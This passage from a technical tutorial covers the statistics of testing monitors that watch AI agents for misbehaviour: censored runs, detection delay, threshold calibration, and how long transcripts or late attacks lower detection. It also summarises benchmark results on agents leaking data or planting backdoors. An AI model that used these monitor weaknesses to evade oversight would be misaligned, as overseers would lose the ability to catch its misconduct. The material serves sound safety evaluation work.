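Labelling runs by the act avoids this, but it excludes the 50 late starters from the detection rate. As in the earlier 200-step example, the 64% is too optimistic if late misbehaviour is subtler. Readers can judge this only if the evaluator also reports how many of the instructed runs had started misbehaving by the time they ended.

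Even the 80% at step 100 is hard to interpret. It averages 95% for the early starters, which the monitor could watch for 60 steps after onset, and 64% for the late starters, which it could watch for only 20. If an agent started at step 70 instead of 80, the average would rise even though the monitor was the same. Counting steps from onset is more informative.

### The cumulative detection curve

Let T be the number of steps from onset to the monitor's first alarm after it. The cumulative detection curve is the probability of an alarm within t steps of onset:

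$$D(t) = \Pr(T \le t)$$

In the first example, D(20) is 64% and D(60) is 95%, regardless of the step at which the agent starts misbehaving. Drawing the curve requires labels that give the step of onset, not just a verdict on the whole run. Benign runs have no onset, so the matching curve counts false alarms from the start of the run.

The evaluator does not observe every run for the same time after onset. If a run reaches its step limit 10 steps after onset without an alarm, the evaluator knows only that T is more than 10. Statisticians call such a run censored. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) explains that medical researchers face the same problem when a patient leaves a trial, or the trial ends, before the event of interest. Statisticians handle censored data with methods called survival analysis.

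Researchers already apply survival analysis to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode. An agent that reaches the 20-step limit without making such a claim is treated as censored at step 20. In a monitor test, the recorded event would be the monitor's alarm instead of the agent's claim.

The standard estimate is the Kaplan–Meier curve. Let n_s be the number of runs that are still under observation, with no alarm so far, when they reach step s after onset. Let a_s be the number of those in which the first alarm comes at that step. Then

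$$\hat{D}(t) = 1 - \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{a_s}{n_s}\right)$$

Each factor is the share of runs that get through one more step without an alarm. A censored run counts in every step up to its end and then leaves the calculation.

Suppose a test has 100 misbehaving runs, of which 40 are short (the step limit cuts them off 10 steps after onset) and 60 are long (they continue for 30 steps after onset). In the first 10 steps, the monitor flags 12 short runs and 18 long ones. Of the 42 long runs still unflagged, it flags 21 in the next 20 steps. The share of runs that goes unflagged for 30 steps is 70/100 × 21/42, or 35%, so D(30) is 65%.

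Simpler calculations can make the detection rate too low or too high. Treating the 28 short runs without an alarm as misses gives 51 flags in 100 runs, or 51%, which is too low. Leaving those 28 out gives 51 in 72, or 71%, which is too high because the short runs with an alarm are still counted. Using only the 60 long runs does give 65%, but it discards the data from the short ones. At 10 steps after onset, the 95% interval is plus or minus 9 points with all 100 runs and 12 points with only the 60 long ones.

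The interval comes from Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses for its own curves:

$$\text{standard error of } \hat{D}(t) = \left(1-\hat{D}(t)\right)\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{a_s}{n_s(n_s - a_s)}}$$

At 30 steps, the formula gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 54% to 77%. When no run is censored, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error from the previous section, and it has the same weaknesses near 0% and 100%. It also ignores clustering. *Many Steps into One* (2026) handles related cases by resampling whole task templates in its bootstrap, and a monitor test can resample whole tasks in the same way.

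Censoring distorts average delays even more than detection rates. In the first example, the average time from onset to a true alarm is 20 steps. If runs end at step 60 and the evaluator averages only the detected runs, the result is about 9 steps, because every slow detection is missing. *Many Steps into One* reports a real case, in which the delay is the time an agent's memory system takes to retire stored shortcuts that have gone stale. Counting unfinished cases at their length so far gives only a lower bound on the average. For some of the retirement rules, allowing for censoring made the estimated delays seven to eight times longer.

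One alternative is the restricted mean, the average of T with every value above some limit replaced by the limit. In the example it is 12.8 steps for a limit of 20 and 19.1 steps for a limit of 60. It does not measure what happens after the limit, so two monitors can be compared only if the limit is the same for both.

To find out what speeds up detection, an evaluator can model the hazard, which is the chance of an alarm at step t in a run that has had none so far. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does this with a logistic regression in which every step of every agent is one row:

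$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta$$

Here h_i(t) is the hazard for run i at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, and β is the effect of the conditions X_i, which could include whether the monitor sees the chain of thought. Each run contributes the steps it has, whatever its length.

### Why the run ended

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct only if the point at which a run was cut off is unrelated to how detectable the run was. In the worked example, this means assuming that the monitor would have caught the unflagged short runs at the same rate as the long ones if the short runs had continued.

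That is reasonable if the evaluator imposed the limit. If the agent finished its side task and ended the run itself, the monitor had no further chance to detect it, so the run should stay in the calculation as a miss. In the worked example, this would lower D(30) from 65% to 51% without any change in the alarms. The record of each run therefore needs to include why it ended.

Token and step limits can also distort the measured detection rate. A token limit ends runs sooner for agents that write more, and such agents may be easier to monitor. A fixed step limit leaves the least time after onset in runs where misbehaviour starts late. If late misbehaviour is also subtler, the right-hand end of the curve will come mainly from runs with early, cruder misbehaviour, and the detection rate there will look too high. The best remedy is to continue each run for a fixed number of steps after onset,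 such as 60, instead of stopping every run at step 100. This is simple when testers insert the misbehaviour at a known step. When misbehaviour is unprompted, testers seldom learn of the onset in time, so they have to set a generous limit and run the extra steps.

No method recovers the curve beyond the longest observation. If no run continues for more than 30 steps after onset, D(60) is a guess.

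### Keeping only some of the runs

Counting only the runs in which the misbehaviour succeeded changes the measured detection rate, because success is related to how easy a run is to detect. An evaluator may still want to do this, and with good reason, since a failed theft does less damage than a completed one.

Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts are clumsy and 40 are skilled. The monitor flags 95% of the clumsy attempts and 60% of the skilled ones, for an overall detection rate of 81%. Half of the clumsy attempts succeed, as do 90% of the skilled ones. Skilled attempts therefore make up 36 of the 66 successes, and the detection rate among successes is 76%. The rate can also be higher among successes than among all attempts. In the password example in the first section, the monitor caught 90% of completed copies but only 86% of all attempts, because some failed attempts left little to detect.

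A short horizon increases the selection bias because only quick attempts succeed before the run ends. With a 5% chance of a true alarm per step, the monitor catches 64% of attempts that take 20 steps and 95% of those that take 60. A test that stops 20 steps after onset and keeps only successful attempts includes only the quick ones.

If an alarm halts the run, the detection rate among successful runs is not a useful measure, because the monitor prevents success in most of the runs it catches and the remaining successes are largely its misses. A monitor that stopped 90 of 100 thefts could have a detection rate of 0% among completed thefts. Evaluators who want to count only successful runs have to let flagged runs continue, or else report the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm, as METR did.

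Selecting transcripts by length has a similar effect. When monitors differ in how much text they can read, as METR's did, an evaluator may compare them only on the transcripts that all of them can process. Suppose 80 of 100 misbehaving transcripts fit every monitor, and the best monitor flags 72 of these and 10 of the 20 longer ones. Its detection rate is 90% on the shared transcripts and 82% on all 100. The selection also makes one monitor's result depend on the others in the comparison. If the evaluator adds an old model that can read only the shortest 50 transcripts, every other monitor's score is then based on those 50 alone.

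The shared set is fine for comparing how well the monitors judge text they can all read, but an estimate of the detection rate in deployment has to include the long transcripts.

### When extra text buries the evidence

So far, we have assumed that the monitor judges each step separately. Many monitors instead read the whole transcript and give one verdict, and longer transcripts are also harder for them to read.

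*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured how text length affects detection by guardrails, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. It surrounded passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks with harmless text from Wikipedia, bringing each text to a total of between 256 and 32,768 words. It varied the position of the passage and tested 15 guardrail configurations on 30,400 such texts. On average, the detection rate for unsafe passages fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest.

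In this design, the share of unsafe text shrinks as the text gets longer, so Chen and colleagues built a second set in which copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text. In that set, the detection rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the drop in the first set therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

The drop in detection rate varied widely between monitors. WildGuard's rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. In 11 of the 15 configurations, the false-alarm rate also fell, by between 3 and 17 points. This suggests that scores drift towards "safe" as the text gets longer. If so, a threshold chosen on short texts is too high for long ones, and setting a new threshold for each length would recover some of the lost detections.

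The guardrails also did best when the unsafe passage was at the beginning or end of a user's prompt. The advantage over the middle grew from 7 points in prompts of 256 words to 31 points in prompts of about 16,000. In text written by a model, only the beginning had a clear advantage. If the advantage at the end carries over to agents, misbehaviour at step 40 could become harder to detect when the run continues to step 100, because it is no longer near the end.

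On texts of 32,768 words, some guardrails stopped giving usable answers. Nearly 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted each one as a wrong answer, which meant a miss on an unsafe text and a false alarm on a safe one. METR's rule of giving unreadable transcripts a score of zero would have added misses but no false alarms. When failures are this common, the choice of scoring rule alone can change a reported rate by tens of points.

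Splitting a long text into pieces helps guardrails classify it. Chen and colleagues used pieces of up to 512 words, ran the guardrail on each and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. At the greatest text length, using 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score of six guardrails from 40 to 78. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine.) But 58% of the test texts were unsafe, so false alarms had little effect on this score. A text of 32,768 words has 128 such pieces, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per piece would become 23% for the whole text. The evaluator therefore has to reset the threshold, just as when a run has more steps.

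These were synthetic texts with one unsafe passage each, so they were somewhat different from an agent's transcript. In the closest variant, which used source code as the filler, the average detection rate of six guardrails fell from 84% to 49%. *Classifier context rot*, a study of monitors on long transcripts, concludes that tests without long transcripts probably overestimate the monitor. It also notes that an agent could exploit the weakness by waiting until late in a session to attack. The study considered only attacks confined to a short part of the transcript, so its findings don't cover misbehaviour spread thinly over a whole run.

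### Why some monitors collapse and others don't

Whether length hurts detection depends heavily on the monitor. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked monitors to decide whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. In each session, a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gave one. Xu drew the correct and leaked values from the same pool, so a monitor could not tell from a single transcript which kind it was seeing.

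The monitor could do better than chance only with a second run, in which Xu repeated the request after changing the other customer's data. If the assistant's answer also changed, it must have come from that data. Some monitors also received this comparison as an explicit rule.

Xu then varied the length of the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. The extra turns were tool calls and results unrelated to the leak, and the assistant stated the crucial value halfway through. Xu measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

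With a single transcript, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as it had to. With the second run and the rule, two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern.

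A drop of 39 points is too large to be noise. Xu's usual test had 80 sessions with a leak and 80 without, which gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 8 points for a monitor near 50%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show what went wrong, since a monitor that blocks everything and one that approves everything both score 50%. The sessions were also synthetic, and comparing two runs is an unusual task for a monitor. Still, the result is good evidence that testing a monitor on short sessions isn't enough to show it will work on long ones, because the short-session scores of the two that collapsed didn't predict the collapse.

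### Why longer reasoning can make monitoring easier

OpenAI found what looks like the opposite in a December 2025 evaluation. Across 13 tests in 24 environments, models that thought for longer before answering were generally easier to monitor. This held when OpenAI raised a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks. A smaller model at high effort could be as capable as a larger one at low effort and easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power.

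The two results are compatible because the added text differed. Xu added turns unrelated to the leak, which lengthened the text without adding evidence. OpenAI's models added their own reasoning, some of which concerned the behaviour the monitor was looking for. Chen and colleagues' repeated passages are an intermediate case, because the share of unsafe text did not shrink but the copies contained nothing new. Detection fell moderately.

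A further experiment by OpenAI supports this explanation. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitoring improved, most for models that had reasoned little at first. It improved less when the monitor was given only the model's answer to the follow-up question, so the benefit came largely from the reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

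Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that, among agent runs in which a hidden side task succeeded, longer runs were generally easier to monitor. But longer transcripts are not always easier to monitor. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught a non-reasoning model about three times as often as its reasoning counterpart, even though the non-reasoning model's transcripts were about a tenth as long.

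In a real agent run, some of the extra steps are routine work and others are further reasoning about the misbehaviour. The two effects may partly cancel, which may be part of why METR found no convincing trend with task length.

An evaluator can separate the effect of added text from the effect of further evidence by lengthening misbehaving transcripts with benign steps from the same agent on the same kind of task. The misbehaviour is unchanged, so any fall in the detection rate at a constant false-alarm rate is due to the added text. To measure the combined effect, the evaluator can let the agent continue for the same number of steps instead. If detection falls in the padded transcripts but rises in the continued ones, the monitor depends on the agent revealing more as it goes on, and is most likely to miss a brief act early in a long run.

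## Monitors that raise an alarm during the run

A monitor that reads finished transcripts can show that an agent stole a password file, but only after the theft. To prevent the theft, the monitor has to score the run while the agent is still working, and its alarm has to stop the agent. Because the alarm ends the run, nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

### What a halted run leaves out

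Suppose an agent plans a theft at step 38 and would carry it out at step 40. A monitor that reads the plan halts the run at step 38. The transcript contains no theft, so an evaluator who labels runs by whether a theft occurred will count the run as benign and the alarm as false. The same evaluator would credit a slower monitor with a detection if it raised its alarm at step 41, after the theft had begun.

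False alarms also distort the count. The monitor from the previous section has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm at each step. If it watches 1,000 runs, 100 of which would start misbehaving at step 40, it will halt about 75 runs before that step. Seven or eight of those would have gone on to misbehave, but the evaluator can't tell which.

In a test environment, where the harm is not real, the evaluator can avoid both problems by recording the alarm and letting the run continue. The complete transcript then shows what the agent did after the alarm.

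### Live tests and replay

In a live test, the alarm affects the agent. In a replay, the evaluator shows the monitor a finished transcript one step at a time, hiding later steps.

Replaying recorded transcripts requires far fewer runs than testing monitors live. An evaluator can use the same 200 transcripts to compare four monitors at ten thresholds each, while a live test of those 40 combinations would take 8,000 runs. If the alarm only ends the run, and the agent doesn't know about the monitor, replay also gives the correct time of the first alarm, because the run would be the same up to that step with or without the monitor.

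Some tests with names that suggest live monitoring use replays of finished runs. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures, has a "LIVE" board that scores the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of finished runs. A deployed monitor could not use these cut-offs, because a run's total length isn't known until it ends.

Replay can mislead badly if the agent carries on after the alarm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic, a small model that predicts during a task whether the agent will fail. It did very well on recorded steps from new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen failing case had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen successful one. They then ran agents on the same tasks with and without the critic. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid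 the agent's last action or added a warning.

On 100 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at most 38.5% of the time with it. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a household simulation in which most attempts fail, the critic raised the success rate of Qwen-3-8B slightly, from 5.8% to at most 8.6%.

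Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple calculation. Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

A 50-task pilot on ALFWorld gave p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%, which comes to a gain of 4.5 points. With the same r and d, the critic would do more harm than good for any agent that fails less than 82% of the time. (Two runs of one task can end differently without any intervention, so r and d both include some luck, though it cancels out on average in the net change.)

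These experiments concern failed tasks rather than misbehaviour, and the benchmarks are small. But a live test of a misbehaviour monitor needs the same design, counting completed tasks and harmful acts both with and without the monitor. If an alarm ends the run for good, every false alarm leaves the task unfinished, and the monitor's only benefit is the harm it prevents.

Retries are another difficulty. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had an agent attempt each task ten times and took the highest monitor score among the safe attempts and the highest among the unsafe ones. Gao notes that this does not simulate a monitor that halts everything at its first alarm. With such a monitor, a false alarm on the second attempt would prevent an unsafe fifth attempt, but Gao's method counts both.

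### Alarms that come before the misbehaviour

*StepShield*, the January 2026 benchmark by Felicia and colleagues, measures when a monitor raises an alarm relative to the start of the misbehaviour. It contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, and a label in every misbehaving run marks the step where the misbehaviour begins. The misbehaviour falls into six categories, such as leaking data, gaining unauthorised access rights and installing hidden backdoors. The main results come from 216 runs that the developers held back for testing, half of them misbehaving and half clean.

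The monitors see one step at a time and judge each action before the agent executes it, so an alarm at onset can still prevent the act. The main measure is the early intervention rate, the share of detected runs in which the first alarm comes at onset or within the next three steps:

$$\text{early intervention rate} = \frac{\text{runs with first alarm 0 to 3 steps after onset}}{\text{misbehaving runs with any alarm}}$$

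The denominator of the early intervention rate leaves out missed runs, so a monitor that caught only 5 of 100 misbehaving runs, all of them immediately, would have a rate of 100%. The fourth column multiplies this rate by the detection rate to give the share of all misbehaving runs that the monitor caught early.

| Monitor | Detection rate | Early intervention rate | Caught early, of all misbehaving runs | False-alarm rate |
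|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| 23 categories of behavioural constraint | 24% | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Text patterns, with unclear steps passed to a model | 76% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Model-based judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 89% | 85% | 6% |
| Model-based judge (o4-mini) | 88% | 97% | 85% | 1% |

The comparison between the two judges depends on the denominator. The o4-mini judge has a clearly higher early intervention rate, but it also misses more misbehaving runs altogether, so both judges catch the same share of misbehaving runs early.

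The text patterns, which are the rule-based monitor from the previous section, have a detection rate of 86%, not far below that of the judges, but they raised over three-quarters of their alarms before any violation. On average, their first alarm came five steps before onset. If only alarms from onset onwards count, their detection rate is below 22%. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 24%, so the patterns did no better than chance. Their false-alarm rate of 78% on clean runs is further evidence of this, since they were mostly matching ordinary code.

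*StepShield* records only the first alarm in each run. This is appropriate for a monitor that halts the agent, since no second alarm can follow. If a person reviews each alarm and lets the run continue after a false one, the monitor might still catch the misbehaviour later, and *StepShield*'s results would understate its usefulness.

### Why early detection falls in longer runs

The early intervention rate of the model-based judge was 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 in runs of 9 to 14 and 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20. The rate for the text patterns also fell, from 0.34 to 0.18.

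Part of this fall comes from how the measure is defined. Many alarms can be late in a 20-step run, but none can be late in a six-step run with onset at step 3, because every step from onset onwards is within the window.

Longer runs also leave more time for false alarms before onset, and these seem to affect the judge's rate a great deal. The rate was 0.68 when onset came in the first quarter of the run and 0.49 when it came in the last. An onset in the last quarter leaves at most a few steps, so an alarm after it can hardly be late. Nearly all the detected runs that earned no credit in that quarter must therefore have had a false alarm first. This makes the fall from 0.71 to 0.47 weak evidence that the judge becomes slower to notice misbehaviour in longer runs.

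The figures by length also come from a different set of 1,278 runs, on which the judge based on GPT-4.1-mini did much worse. It detected 62% of misbehaving runs, compared with 95% on the held-out set, and raised false alarms in 36% of clean runs, compared with 6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to the clean runs in the larger set, which were unusually hard for the judge. That may explain the false alarms but not the lower detection rate, which is calculated only from misbehaving runs. The misbehaving runs must differ as well, and Felicia and colleagues don't explain how.

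Language models wrote all 9,429 runs, working from 127 patterns based on real incidents and security databases. The prompt for a misbehaving run specified the violation and the step at which to introduce it. This gives the run a clear onset, but a real agent may drift into misbehaviour through a series of steps that are each defensible. The runs are also short, averaging 12.7 steps.

Even here, the labels for when misbehaviour starts are uncertain, and if a label is one step late, an immediate detection counts as a premature alarm. According to the paper's main text, experts reviewed every run, but according to the appendix, they reviewed only the runs flagged by an automatic check and a 20% sample of the rest. Three security engineers read 100 misbehaving runs, and their consensus judgements had an early intervention rate of 0.92, so a monitor can't be expected to reach 1.

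### Setting one threshold for the whole run

To limit false alarms, the evaluator needs a threshold that works for runs whose length isn't known in advance. *E-valuator* sets it from the highest score in each benign run. A run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate per run depends only on how these maxima are distributed. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to model run length or the correlation between steps.

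The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n benign runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Score every step and write down the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\text{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k\right) \le \delta$$

Here α is the tolerable false-alarm rate, δ is the tolerable risk that the sample produces a threshold with a false-alarm rate above α, and Bin is the binomial distribution. Taking the 95th percentile of the maxima would give a threshold that is too low in about half of all samples, so the procedure moves to higher maxima until the risk is at most δ.

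With α and δ both at 5%, the threshold for the 200 benign runs in the first section is the fifth-highest maximum. Four runs exceed it, compared with ten when the evaluator aimed for a measured rate of exactly 5%.

The highest threshold that the procedure can choose is the largest maximum in the sample. Even this is too low if all n runs happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. That probability must be at most δ, so the minimum number of benign runs is

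$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the procedure needs at least 59 runs for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. With fewer runs, it sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. These minimums are the same as for a test that finds no misses, because the calculation is the same. *E-valuator*'s own experiments use stricter settings, which require 116 runs for a rate of 5%.

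An evaluator should collect more than the minimum sample, because a small sample forces the threshold higher than necessary, so the monitor detects less misbehaviour. The last column shows the average false-alarm rate if no scores are tied.

| Benign runs | Threshold for α = δ = 5% | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest maximum | 1.7% |
| 200 | 5th highest | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% |

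The procedure works with any score. *E-valuator* uses an estimate of how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad run than in a good one, rather than the monitor's raw score. If this ratio were known exactly, it would be an e-value, and a threshold of 1/α would need no calibration runs. In the paper's experiments, a bad run was one in which the agent got the task wrong. On HotPotQA, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, the ratio caught 78% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 31%, while raw scores caught 36% with a rate of 12%. The ratio caught more partly because its false-alarm rate was closer to the target.

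### When the calibrated threshold fails

The limit on false alarms holds only if the calibration runs are independent and come from the same source as later runs. Gao tested this with probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. Gao used 100 benign cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%. On 75 new cases, the rate was 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for two others. If the new cases had come from the same source, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been 0.17%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

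The minimum of 59 or 299 runs must also be independent, and several runs of one task count as fewer. In a second benchmark, Gao had many runs but only 23 independent benign tasks for calibration, and even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports that the monitor abstained, because reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

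A valid threshold can also miss every unsafe case. Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo when scored attempt by attempt, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with unacceptably high false-alarm rates.

### Detection rate and delay together

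Statisticians have long studied how to raise an alarm quickly, originally for quality control in factories. Their theory of change detection uses two measures. The detection delay, called T in the previous section, is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm after it. The time to false alarm is the number of steps of benign work before the monitor raises an alarm.

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from step to step, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raising an alarm when it passes a threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this is close to the best possible method when false alarms are rare. Its average delay, in the worst case, is about

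$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where γ is the average time to false alarm and I is the average evidence from each step after onset (the logarithm of how much likelier the score is under misbehaviour). In the previous section's bell-curve example, I is 1.23²/2, or 0.76. With a false alarm every 500 steps on average, the delay is about 8 steps, compared with 20 for a monitor that judges each step separately. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 3 steps. These figures assume independent steps and known score distributions, so a real monitor will probably be slower.

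Reporting only the detection rate can hide a long delay. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict task failures and compared it with older methods by replaying recorded runs. When thresholds were set for 10% false alarms, two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the end of the run, too late to be of much use. The new monitor caught 56% to 93% across the four benchmarks and raised its alarms considerably earlier.

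Reporting only the delay is just as misleading. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler alternative to *E-valuator*, called CRC Monitor after conformal risk control, the method that sets its threshold. It raises an alarm as soon as a single score crosses the threshold and ignores the earlier scores. If k of n benign calibration runs trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable as long as

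$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, this requires only 19 benign runs instead of 59, and with 200 runs it allows nine alarms instead of four. The guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration samples, and the rate for any one sample may well be above 5%.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a test of two monitors on conversations in which people tried to get a model to say something harmful. CRC Monitor detected 32% of the harmful conversations and *E-valuator* detected 54%. CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for *E-valuator*. The article doesn't give the false-alarm target for this comparison.

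CRC Monitor's much lower average delay may not mean it is faster, because the two averages cover different conversations. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only in the conversations that a monitor correctly flags. *E-valuator* would still average 55% if it caught the same 32% as early as CRC Monitor did and the other 22% after 97% of the conversation on average. This case is extreme, but the published averages don't rule it out.

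Including the misses makes the difference disappear. If a missed conversation counts as running to its end, the average share that takes place before the monitor steps in is

$$0.32 \times 26\% + 0.68 \times 100\% \approx 76\%$$

for CRC Monitor and 0.54 × 55% + 0.46 × 100%, also about 76%, for *E-valuator*. The choice then depends on when the harm occurs. An early alarm is worth more if the model tends to give in near the start, and a higher detection rate is worth more if the worst reply usually comes last.

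The comparison is fairer when the detection rates are equal. At a target of 20% false alarms, both monitors caught about 80% of a small Mistral model's wrong solutions to mathematical problems, CRC Monitor after 35% of the solution and *E-valuator* after 40%. The order was reversed in most of *E-valuator*'s own experiments, where a threshold on the raw score was slower. Those experiments used different agents and scoring models, so it is unclear which method is faster in general.

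Schirmer and colleagues also count the delay from the start of the conversation. A monitor then appears slow if the harm starts late, and an alarm before any harm counts as a fast detection. The cumulative detection curve from the previous section avoids these problems because it starts at onset and keeps the missed runs in the denominator. However, it requires a label for the onset, and these conversations are labelled only as a whole.

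## What goes wrong when testing stops on a good result

A monitor's score can be misleading if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop collecting runs, even if the threshold is well chosen and the runs are the right length.

The first section described a test of whether a monitor detects more than 80% of misbehaving runs. To pass, the monitor had to flag at least 45 of 50 runs, or 90%, and a monitor with a true rate of exactly 80% had a 4.8% chance of passing by luck. If the evaluator instead checks the results after every ten runs and declares a pass as soon as the measured rate is at least 90%, the same monitor passes 43% of the time. Most of these passes come at the first check, because the monitor has a 38% chance of flagging at least nine of the first ten runs.

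In optional stopping, an evaluator decides whether to continue testing based on the results so far, then analyses the data as if the number of runs had been fixed in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this "peeking" and notes that it invalidates the usual interpretation of p-values and confidence intervals.

### Optional stopping and planned early stops

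A test can validly stop early if its design allows for it. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, contrasts optional stopping with planned tests that use a stricter cut-off at each look (an inspection of the accumulated results at which the test might stop). The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, for example, allowed for five looks and lowered the cut-off at each one to keep the overall type I error rate at its intended level.

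Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results is also harmless. If the computing budget runs out after 37 runs, the evaluator can analyse those 37 as usual. On the other hand, a test that ends at exactly 50 runs, as planned, can still suffer from optional stopping if the evaluator would have stopped at 20 after a good start. An error rate describes what would happen over many repetitions of the test, including those in which the results came out differently. (Some Bayesian statisticians reject this reasoning and consider the stopping rule irrelevant.)

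Optional stopping rarely feels like cheating. An evaluator finds that a new monitor beats the old one, but not significantly, and adds another 50 runs. A team ends its test when the monitor reaches the detection rate required for release. Someone blames a poor batch on a slow server and reruns it. A red team goes a week without finding an act that the monitor misses, so it stops looking.

### More false findings

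In 1969, the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how often repeated testing produces a significant result when there is no real effect. The table shows their figures for normally distributed data, tested at the 5% significance level after each batch of equal size.

| Looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
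| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would produce at least one false finding 23% of the time, and ten would 40% of the time. The figures in the table are lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so an unremarkable result at one look will probably be followed by another at the next. McPherson brought the problem to doctors' attention in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits the note with making the earlier mathematics accessible to doctors.

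The error rate rises more slowly for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a monitor raises a flag, than for normally distributed data. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints the 1969 figures for both. When the test is run after every result, the error rate for yes-or-no outcomes is 5.5% by the tenth result and 22.7% by the hundredth, compared with 19.4% and 37.4% for normally distributed data. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) produced almost the same figures for yes-or-no outcomes, and reached 26% by the 150th result.

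The reason is that small samples can rarely reach significance. Suppose the evaluator in the opening example checks after every ten runs for a p-value below 5% instead of a detection rate of 90%. Ten runs can never be enough, because a monitor with a true rate of 80% flags all ten 10.7% of the time. The later checks require 20 flags out of 20, 28 out of 30, 37 out of 40 or 45 out of 50. That monitor's chances of passing for the first time at these four checks are 1.2%, 3.6%, 0.8% and 2.1%, so the total error rate is 7.7%.

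That is well above the 4.8% for a single test of 50 runs, but far below the 43% for the evaluator who tests until the detection rate reaches 90%. A smaller sample needs a higher detection rate to reach the same p-value, whereas a fixed target rate is the same for ten runs as for fifty. A release requirement stated only as a detection rate is therefore especially easy to meet by luck.

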